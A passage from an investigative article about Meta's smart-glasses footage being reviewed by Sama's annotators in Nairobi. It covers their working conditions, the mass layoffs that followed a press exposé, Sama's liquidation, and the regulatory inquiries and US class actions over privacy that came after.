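Annotators saw whatever Meta's filters missed. According to The Next Web, they had no way to flag a clip they thought someone had recorded without consent, and they risked their jobs if they refused the work. The Swedish newspapers describe an office with surveillance cameras, a ban on personal phones and shifts of up to ten hours. Sama's contracts typically included a confidentiality agreement. One worker told the reporters that anyone who started asking questions would be gone.

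That was a prediction and not an account of a dismissal, but Sama's history gave its staff some reason to believe it.

### The night shift

Grace, the night-shift annotator, told Arends that she arrived for her shifts at ten in the evening, checked in with a biometric scan and started Sama's attendance software. She said Meta's own system ran at the same time and recorded her productivity and bathroom breaks until she logged off at six.

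Grace earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month before tax, about $230. That is roughly $1.30 an hour if she worked 22 nights a month. She said it wasn't really enough but kept her from being "totally broke".

Even so, a job at Sama was better than what many young people in Nairobi could otherwise get. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a trial in which economists randomly assigned 1,115 applicants for Sama's training to receive the training and a referral to a job at Sama, to receive only the training, or to be in a comparison group. Those who got both earned 37 per cent more per month than the comparison group, while those who got only the training earned no more after two and a half years. Because the gain came from the job, annotators had a lot to lose by annoying their employer.

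### Who the secrecy protects

Most of the office rules also protect the people in the footage. An annotator with a phone at their desk could photograph the woman changing beside the bed and post the picture online, much as gig workers in Venezuela did with the Roomba images. And an annotator who recognises somebody shouldn't be free to tell others what they saw.

But annotators without phones can't document what they see on screen, which is one reason the newspapers had to rely on testimony. A broad confidentiality agreement can also stop annotators from telling anyone that such clips exist. That helps protect the woman from gossip in Nairobi, but it makes her less likely to find out that somebody there watched her undress.

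Sama could have written an agreement that barred annotators from copying a clip or revealing who is in it, but still let them describe the kinds of footage they receive or report a problem to a regulator. The workers' published accounts don't identify any wearer, so they embarrassed Meta and Sama without exposing the people filmed any further.

Workers may not know exactly what they have promised. Kauna Malgwi, a former Facebook moderator at Sama, asked the company for the personal data it held on her and received only part of the agreement she had signed, according to a Rest of World article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Someone who can't reread an agreement will probably assume, to be safe, that it forbids everything. The Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that campaigns for better pay and mental health care, also wants to end what Koebler calls "draconian"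 non-disclosure agreements.

### Sama before the glasses

Sama began as a non-profit called Samasource and later became a for-profit company. Vota, who once supported the idea behind it, reports that the Rockefeller Foundation gave it about $1.6 million for its work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015. Samasource wanted workers to gain skills and leave for better jobs within two years, but Grace stayed for more than ten years.

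Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data. From 2019, Sama's staff in Nairobi also moderated Facebook, reviewing posts that showed violence and sexual abuse, and the company came to provide most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). About three dozen Sama workers labelled disturbing text for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to train software to filter it out. Sama dropped that work in early 2022. Vota notes that most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects and the others lost their jobs.

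Sama's best-known dismissal is of Daniel Motaung, who led an attempt to unionise the Facebook moderators in 2019. In his dismissal letter, Sama said his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama maintains that it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Whatever the reason, an annotator who had heard about the letter could reasonably conclude that upsetting Sama's biggest client was dangerous.

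Motaung sued Sama and Meta in 2022. In January 2023 Sama stopped moderating content and cut about 200 jobs, and nearly 200 moderators then sued as well. Doctors assessed 144 of them and found severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in 81 per cent. The Next Web credits this figure to a 2022 investigation by Time, but it comes from medical reports that the moderators' side filed in court in 2024. The people assessed were suing over their treatment, so the share among all of Sama's moderators may have been lower.

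Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the cases go ahead. The labour court has since ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to a news summary in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*. This ruling may not be a final judgment, since Kenyan courts had earlier sided with the moderators on preliminary points.

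Thirty former moderators are also suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them, under the code name MAE, accuses the companies of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who did not comply. The allegation comes from someone seeking damages, but it closely matches what the annotator told the Swedish reporters.

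### From publication to redundancy

The newspapers published their investigation on 27 February 2026, and Grace says the queues were empty around midnight. Meta paused its work with Sama in March, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors* reports that Meta said it stopped while it looked into the concerns.

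The pause may not have been complete, because Arends describes Grace as still working nights in April. Either Sama kept paying annotators to come in when they had nothing to annotate, or Meta stopped only some of the work.

Meta then gave Sama formal notice that it was ending their contract in Nairobi. Sama said it had tried to save the contract and failed, in a press release quoted in Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*. On 16 April, 48 days after the investigation appeared, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees.

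Those employees got six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that the layoffs would take effect at the end of April. Kenya's Employment Act entitles people in this position to a month's notice or a month's pay instead, so six days' notice would be lawful only if Sama paid them for the rest of the month.

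Sama laid off 1,108 workers, far more than the 32 people the reporters interviewed, although WeeTracker's headline suggests that the dismissed workers were the same ones who had talked to the press. Some of those interviewed may well have lost their jobs. The layoffs may also have included people who never worked on the glasses, since Sama held several contracts with Meta.

### Why Meta ended the contract

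Meta told the BBC that it ended the contract because Sama's staff or services "don't meet our standards". It did not specify which standards Sama had failed to meet or when it had noticed. Sama defended the quality of its work and said Meta had never notified it of any failure.

Sama needed other clients, so it had an obvious interest in denying that its work was poor. But Grace says the annotators did everything in Meta's software, and Meta's system measured their productivity, so Meta would probably have had figures to support the charge if the labelling was bad. Meta also can't easily blame Sama for the intimate clips, since Meta chose and filtered the footage before it reached Nairobi.

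Meta might have meant working conditions, because it has said it requires "industry-leading conditions" from its partners. But former moderators had been suing over conditions at Sama since 2022, and Meta kept giving the company work, so it would be odd for Meta to discover the problem only in the spring of 2026.

Naftali Wambalo, who co-founded the Africa Tech Workers Movement, says Meta was retaliating against workers who spoke out and that the standards in question were "standards of secrecy". Grace's account partly supports this. She says Sama's staff heard that the exposé was the reason for the cut, and that after it appeared, people at the company began looking for whoever had leaked. She remembers the warning as "if we find you, we are going to deal with you".

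This is one worker's recollection, and she was repeating what others had told her about Meta's reasons. Sama's managers may not have known why Meta left, or may have found it convenient to blame the leakers. The threat came from inside Sama, so it is better evidence that Sama wanted to punish people than evidence that Meta did.

Meta's explanation and Wambalo's could also both be true. If Meta expected Sama to keep its staff from talking about the footage, Sama fell short of that standard when workers spoke to journalists. Meta could rule this out by naming the standard it says Sama missed.

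HapaKenya (2026) suggests that growing legal and regulatory pressure on both companies had more to do with the end of the contract. The lawsuits in Kenya gave Meta a reason to reduce its business there, and Kenya's data protection authority had begun looking into the glasses. But the lawsuits had been running for almost four years, so they better explain why Meta might have wanted to leave than why it left in April.

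The contract may also have been close to its end. The Standard wrote that Meta had decided not to renew it, and a client can let a contract expire without any complaint about the supplier. If the contract was about to expire, Meta would soon have had to decide whether to renew it anyway, and the investigation may have settled that decision against Sama.

The timing makes it very likely that the investigation led Meta to end Sama's contract. Meta says it paused the work to look into the concerns, and the work never resumed. But the timing doesn't establish Meta's motive, because the company could have acted just as quickly to punish the workers, protect its reputation, limit its legal risk or drop a supplier it no longer trusted.

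Meta's motive for ending the contract matters for judging the company, but it matters less to annotators elsewhere, who saw colleagues describe what was on their screens and more than a thousand people lose their jobs seven weeks later. Annotators who consider talking to a reporter will remember that, even if nobody at Meta meant it as a warning.

### The workers since April

Sama said it was supporting the employees it laid off "with care and respect". Grace told Arends that it offered them only counselling, and that they didn't trust the counsellors, who ate lunch with senior managers. Distill Intelligence reported that another former employee complained of receiving no compensation.

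Kenyan law also requires severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each full year of service. For Grace, that would be at least five months' wages, or 150,000 shillings (about $1,150). She may have been talking about help beyond what the law requires, but if Sama didn't pay her severance, it owes her that amount.

Finding another job may be difficult, because more than a thousand people with similar skills started looking at once in April. In the trial that Vota describes, people who had left Sama still earned more than the comparison group, but they had left one at a time while the company was hiring. Grace said in June that she was still working out what to do next.

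By November Sama was closing. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company told creditors it was winding down its operations and liquidating its assets. Sama cited the lawsuits, but losing Meta probably hurt it too. Anyone with an unpaid claim against Sama, whether an annotator owed severance or a moderator awarded damages, now has to compete with its other creditors.

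This makes it more important whether the workers can hold Meta responsible. Meta argues in the moderators' cases that it never employed them. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, the organisation behind the Kenyan complaint about the glasses, called in November for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The Lab argues that workers currently have to pursue a contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work. The contractor's liquidation strengthens that argument.

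Vota writes that Meta took the labelling elsewhere, but doesn't name a new contractor. Meta would have had other companies to choose from. SOMO, a Dutch research group cited by Arends, counted at least 30 intermediaries that Meta and four other technology companies use for data work. When Sama stopped moderating Facebook in 2023, Meta moved that work to another outsourcing company, Majorel.

Meta may also have brought the labelling in-house or automated more of it. But in August its spokesperson was still describing how it filters footage before review, which suggests that people were still looking at wearers' pictures.

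## What regulators and an American court have taken up

Within five weeks of the investigation, data protection authorities in Britain, Ireland and Kenya had begun asking about the glasses, and American buyers had gone to court. Regulators and courts can make Meta hand over its records, which the reporters couldn't do. So far, almost everything made public through these proceedings is a question or an allegation, and the rulings reported in the American case are about who runs the case rather than whether Meta did anything wrong.

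### Letters from London and Dublin

The UK Information Commissioner's Office and Ireland's Data Protection Commission wrote to Meta within a week of publication, according to Figueiredo and Brandstätter's *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses* (2026). They asked how Meta protects the personal data the glasses capture. Meta responded with its usual points about sharing and filtering.

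A letter like this is a request for information, and it doesn't mean the regulator thinks a company has broken the law. It is unclear whether either authority later opened a formal inquiry.

The Irish letter matters most for the EU because, under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main establishment, and Meta's is in Dublin. A wearer in Gothenburg can still complain to IMY, the Swedish authority, but IMY would normally pass a complaint about Meta's review system to the Irish regulator. The Irish regulator then investigates, drafts a decision and sends it to its counterparts in the other countries affected. If they object and the regulators can't resolve the dispute, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, decides by a vote that binds the Irish regulator.

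In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States without adequate protection. The regulator had not planned to impose a fine, but the European Data Protection Board told it to. That inquiry took almost three years, so the regulator's nine months of silence about the glasses is weak evidence of how seriously it takes them.

The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which would be more than $6.5 billion for Meta, based on its 2024 revenue. The regulator can also order a company to stop using data, delete it or stop sending it abroad. Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, with similar powers, and its regulator can act without waiting for the Irish one.

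Either regulator could establish whether any of the footage came from Europe, which the annotators couldn't do. Meta knows which accounts the pictures came from and could check which pictures it put in Sama's queues. The regulators could also ask for the risk assessment that the GDPR requires before a company uses data in ways likely to put people at high risk. If Meta wrote one for human review, it should show whether the company expected clips from bathrooms and what it planned to do about them.

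### The question in the European Parliament

On 4 March, 35 members of the European Parliament put a written question to the European Commission, titled *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta's smart glasses* (Dibrani, Fritzon and colleagues, 2026). They asked what the Commission would do, together with national authorities, to make Meta comply with the rules on consent and transfers. Twenty-five of the signatories belong to the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, and the others include liberals, Greens and members of the Left.

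They wrote that the Swedish newspapers had "revealed" that the glasses can record private situations without the user's awareness, but called the same reports "allegations" a paragraph later. "Allegations" is more accurate, since nobody had yet tested the workers' accounts.

They filed it as a priority question, which the Commission is supposed to answer within three weeks. But the Commission couldn't promise much in its answer, because it doesn't enforce the GDPR against companies. It can press national regulators and take a country to court for failing to apply EU law. Its most direct influence here is over the adequacy decision for Kenya, which it would have to adopt itself.

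Second, the politicians asked for an assessment of how proposed changes to the GDPR would affect people's privacy. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed stating in the law that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they develop AI. The signatories were using the glasses as an argument in that debate, and their argument depends little on whether the woman in the bedroom was Swedish or Canadian.

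*Filmed by Meta's glasses without their knowledge* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) describes a second question, which liberal members asked in June. It concerns men who secretly film women in the street, so it is a complaint about wearers, not annotators.

### Kenya's investigation

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner confirmed on 31 March that it had "already commenced investigations" into the glasses, according to Tongola's *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses* (2026). The Oversight Lab, which presented Sama employees' accounts to the regulator, had petitioned it on 6 March. More than 150 organisations and individuals then signed a letter in support.

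Besides the annotators' accounts, the petition as Tongola describes it covers mass surveillance, the recording of people without their consent, and whether Meta unlawfully used Kenyans' data to train its AI. The office could address these other issues without deciding whether an annotator in Nairobi saw footage of a stranger undressing in another country. But it said its investigation covers how Meta uses personal data from the glasses, particularly to train AI, which is broad enough to include Sama's work.

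Kenya is also the best place to investigate that work. Its Data Protection Act applies to companies that handle personal data in Kenya, wherever the people in the footage live. The office can summon witnesses and demand documents, so it could ask for the instructions Meta gave Sama, the contract between them and any records of staff reporting sensitive clips. It could also question annotators, who would not have to rely on a journalist to keep their names secret. Sama's liquidation makes this more urgent, since a company winding down has fewer staff to find old files and less reason to keep them.

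The office can fine Meta far less than European regulators can. Its maximum penalty is 5 million shillings or 1 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is *lower*, according to Ngugi's *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait* (2026). For Meta the limit is 5 million shillings, or about $38,000, roughly what fourteen annotators on Grace's pay earned in a year. An order to change how Meta handles data would matter more. One of the office's earlier cases ended with a company deleting biometric data it had collected.

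The office running the investigation is also changing leaders. Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's first data commissioner, began a six-year term in November 2020 and could not serve another. By 9 November 2026 the president had nominated Lydia Chelagat, a senior lawyer at the country's communications regulator, but parliament still had to vet her. If the investigation is still open when she takes over, she will have to decide how hard to pursue it. Ngugi notes that commentators have questioned the office's staff, budget and authority.

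The office has promised to publish its findings when it finishes. The EU considers whether a country has an effective, independent regulator before issuing an adequacy decision, which gives the office a reason to investigate well. But it also has a reason to be careful, since the government wants more outsourcing work and Meta was until recently one of the sector's biggest clients.

### The inquiry in Texas

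The attorney general of Texas is also investigating the glasses. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026) presents the investigation as a case about biometric data, meaning body measurements that can identify someone. Texas has a law specifically on biometric data, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had run face recognition on people's photos without permission.

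That law covers data such as fingerprints, voiceprints and records of face geometry. Drawing a box around a face doesn't record its geometry, and a clip of someone on the toilet may contain no biometric data. The inquiry could therefore reveal whether Meta's software extracts face or voice data from what wearers record without examining the review in Nairobi. Texas can also act against misleading advertising, which would cover Meta's privacy promises, but it is unclear whether the attorney general is looking at those.

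### What the American buyers say they lost

Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of Los Angeles sued Meta on 4 March in the federal court in San Francisco, five days after the investigation appeared. They also sued Luxottica of America, a subsidiary of EssilorLuxottica. Bartone had bought her glasses from Meta's website and Canu his at a Sunglass Hut. They filed the suit as a class action, seeking to represent everyone in the United States who bought a pair.

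The plaintiffs' first claims were about how Meta sold the glasses. Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), an article by a law firm that does not represent the plaintiffs, lists claims of false advertising, fraud, breach of contract and several violations of consumer law. The plaintiffs are asking for money and for an order that could change how the companies advertise and operate the glasses.

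Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 26 March with 19 plaintiffs, centers on the slogan "designed for privacy, controlled by you", which Meta put on a web page about the glasses and privacy. It also cites other promises. Meta told buyers "You're in control of your data and content" and wrote that when people use the camera for AI features, it takes steps to protect them, "like removing key identifiable information". The last promise is the most useful to the plaintiffs because a court can check whether Meta removed the information, while it is harder to say what would make "designed for privacy" false.

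The plaintiffs say they paid a price premium because Meta had described the glasses as private, and that they would have paid less, or nothing, if they had known that contractors might watch. They don't claim that the glasses failed to work. If a buyer paid $300 for a pair but would have paid only $270 knowing about the annotators, the loss is $30. On this theory the harm happens when the buyer pays, so the loss is the same for someone who never used the assistant. With a million such buyers, the companies would owe $30 million.

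This helps the plaintiffs, because they don't have to show that an annotator saw them. But they have to show that the premium exists and how big it is. The Clarkson complaint cites a survey in which 52 per cent of Americans had decided against a product or service because of worries about their data, and points to iPhone owners, most of whom refused to let apps track them when asked. Those figures suggest that privacy matters to buyers, but they don't show how much it is worth to them in money. Plaintiffs in such cases usually hire an expert who asks people to choose between versions of a product with different features and prices, and uses their choices to estimate what a feature is worth.

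Meta can point out in reply that people kept buying the glasses in large numbers after the story broke. If buyers who know about the story still pay full price, the promise of privacy may have added almost nothing to the price people were willing to pay. The plaintiffs could answer that many later buyers never heard about the annotators in Nairobi and that Meta kept advertising privacy to them.

The date of purchase may also matter. The lawyers say Meta stepped up its privacy advertising after slow sales in 2024, so someone who bought a pair in 2023 can't have relied on that campaign. But Meta was already making privacy promises in September 2023, when it said the glasses were "built with privacy at their core", according to *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026).

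### Where the complaint goes further than the workers

The lawyers took their account of the work in Nairobi from the newspapers, and several of their allegations are stronger than what the workers told reporters. They write that those who raise concerns "are fired", whereas one worker predicted that such people would be gone. They write that face blurring "does not work", whereas the workers said that it sometimes leaves faces visible. They also write that "thousands" of annotators look at the footage. More than 1,100 people lost their jobs when Meta left Sama, and some of them may not have worked on the glasses.

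The lawyers also allege that taking a photo or starting a recording sends the image to Meta, which stores it and trains AI on it. That contradicts Meta's account of how it handles ordinary photos and videos, and if Meta is right, the allegation is wrong for most of what people film. The claim that Meta has known since 2021 that reviewers would see intimate footage seems doubtful, because visual queries only began in 2024.

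American lawyers have to write a complaint before they can demand the other side's documents, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case early has to assume that the facts alleged in it are true. A ruling that lets the case continue would therefore not confirm what the annotators say they saw.

### Meta's answer in court

A Meta spokesperson told Fortune, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them," according to *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026). Barnes & Thornburg expect the company to argue that it disclosed human review in its terms and privacy policy. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer, told Gioino he found the workers' accounts horrifying but was unsure whether Meta is liable, partly because its terms say that review can be manual.

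Courts in California ask what a reasonable consumer would have understood, and earlier cases could support either side. In 2008 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled, in a case about fruit snacks, that shoppers don't have to read the small print to correct a misleading claim on the front of the packet. In 2023 it ruled, in a case about shampoo, that the small print counts if the front is merely ambiguous.

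Much depends on how the judge, Edward Chen, reads the slogan. If he takes "controlled by you" as a promise that nobody sees a wearer's pictures without permission, a line in the AI terms won't protect Meta. If he takes it as a vague boast that could equally refer to the recording light and the settings menu, a buyer who wanted to know more could have looked. The first reading seems closer to how most people would understand the slogan, particularly next to "You're in control of your data and content". But judges sometimes dismiss phrases like "designed for privacy", on their own, as advertising talk.

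### Whether anyone watched the plaintiffs

By late March the lawyers had added a second group, people who used the glasses, whether or not they paid for them. These users say Meta recorded and shared their private moments without consent. Their claim, unlike the one about price, depends on what happened to each person's footage.

The complaint alleges "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something that a plaintiff thinks is true but can't yet prove, that Meta sent images and sound from Bartone's glasses to Sama. It makes the same claim, almost word for word, about the glasses of Chandra Balderson, another plaintiff. Neither woman says that she recognised herself in anything a worker described, and the newspapers published so few details that she could hardly have done so.

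The lawyers also try to put a value on this loss. They argue that Meta got training data for free while other companies pay for it, and they cite Neon, an app that pays people up to 30 cents a minute for recordings of their phone calls. They warn of blackmail and identity theft as well, but the breach they cite happened at a contractor for other companies and did not involve Sama.

Other plaintiffs sued that month on different grounds. Canady's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 11 March, relies on the federal Wiretap Act and on California's privacy act, which allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of loss. Wiretapping law generally doesn't stop people from recording conversations they take part in, so Meta can argue that a question to its assistant is a message to Meta. That argument is much weaker for a false activation, when the wearer was talking to somebody else.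 Burman's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a state court in Los Angeles, also raises the privacy of wearers' children. Lowey Dannenberg's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) names Sama as a defendant alongside Meta and Luxottica.

In July Judge Chen appointed lawyers from three firms, including Clarkson, to lead the federal litigation, rejecting a rival bid led by Lowey Dannenberg, according to Daily Journal's *Chen taps Cotchett team to lead Meta AI glasses privacy class action* (2026). Swift's *US litigation over privacy of Meta AI glasses gets lead plaintiff counsel* (2026) reports that Meta's use of privacy as a selling point was a factor in the choice. Chen was deciding who was best placed to argue the case, and he made no finding that the selling point was false.

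### The people who never bought the glasses

On 31 August the new team filed an amended complaint that added "bystanders", people recorded by the glasses who had never bought or worn a pair. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes dozens of consumers suing together. This is probably the suit by more than 70 people that The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) reported in September.

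Bystanders can't claim to have overpaid, so their case rests on privacy. The lawyers argue that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed can't have agreed to let people overseas view the recording, because Meta never told bystanders that this might happen. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, quotes the lawyers' broader claim that no bystander anywhere had a chance to consent.

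The argument about consent is clever because it makes the recording light and Meta's small print almost irrelevant. Proving who belongs to the group would be much harder. A buyer has a receipt and a user has an account, but a woman who walked past the glasses in a supermarket has neither. She would need to know that the wearer was using the assistant, not filming for the album, and that Meta kept the picture. Meta could perhaps find her by searching its stored footage for her face, but a privacy lawsuit ought not to encourage that. The woman in the bedroom would have one of the strongest claims, if she is American and ever learns that the clip exists.

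Hall told Gioino that privacy laws protect the people wearing the glasses but not the people they film. Judge Chen will now partly decide whether that is right. In October, Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* still described the bystanders as a proposed class, and they can't sue as a group unless he approves the class.

### What Meta might have to hand over

If the case gets past Meta's objections, both sides will have to exchange documents and answer questions under oath. The plaintiffs could ask how Meta chose clips for review, how many it sent to Nairobi, whether Bartone's pictures were among them and how often its filter missed a face. They could also request Meta's marketing research, which may show what the company thought buyers understood by "controlled by you". They could request its messages to Sama from the weeks before Meta ended the contract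 too, since the lawyers allege that workers lost their jobs for raising concerns.

In another suit, filed in California in the autumn, a wearer says his glasses recorded several of his conversations although he hadn't said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. To defend itself, Meta would probably have to explain how often this happens and what it does with the recordings.

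The public may see little of this. Companies routinely ask judges to keep internal documents confidential, and most class actions that survive the early stages end in a settlement, usually without the company admitting anything. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over a decade to settle a child safety case, as Hong notes. Under a settlement over the glasses, Meta could pay buyers some money and change the wording on its website without revealing to anyone outside the company how many bedrooms the annotators saw.
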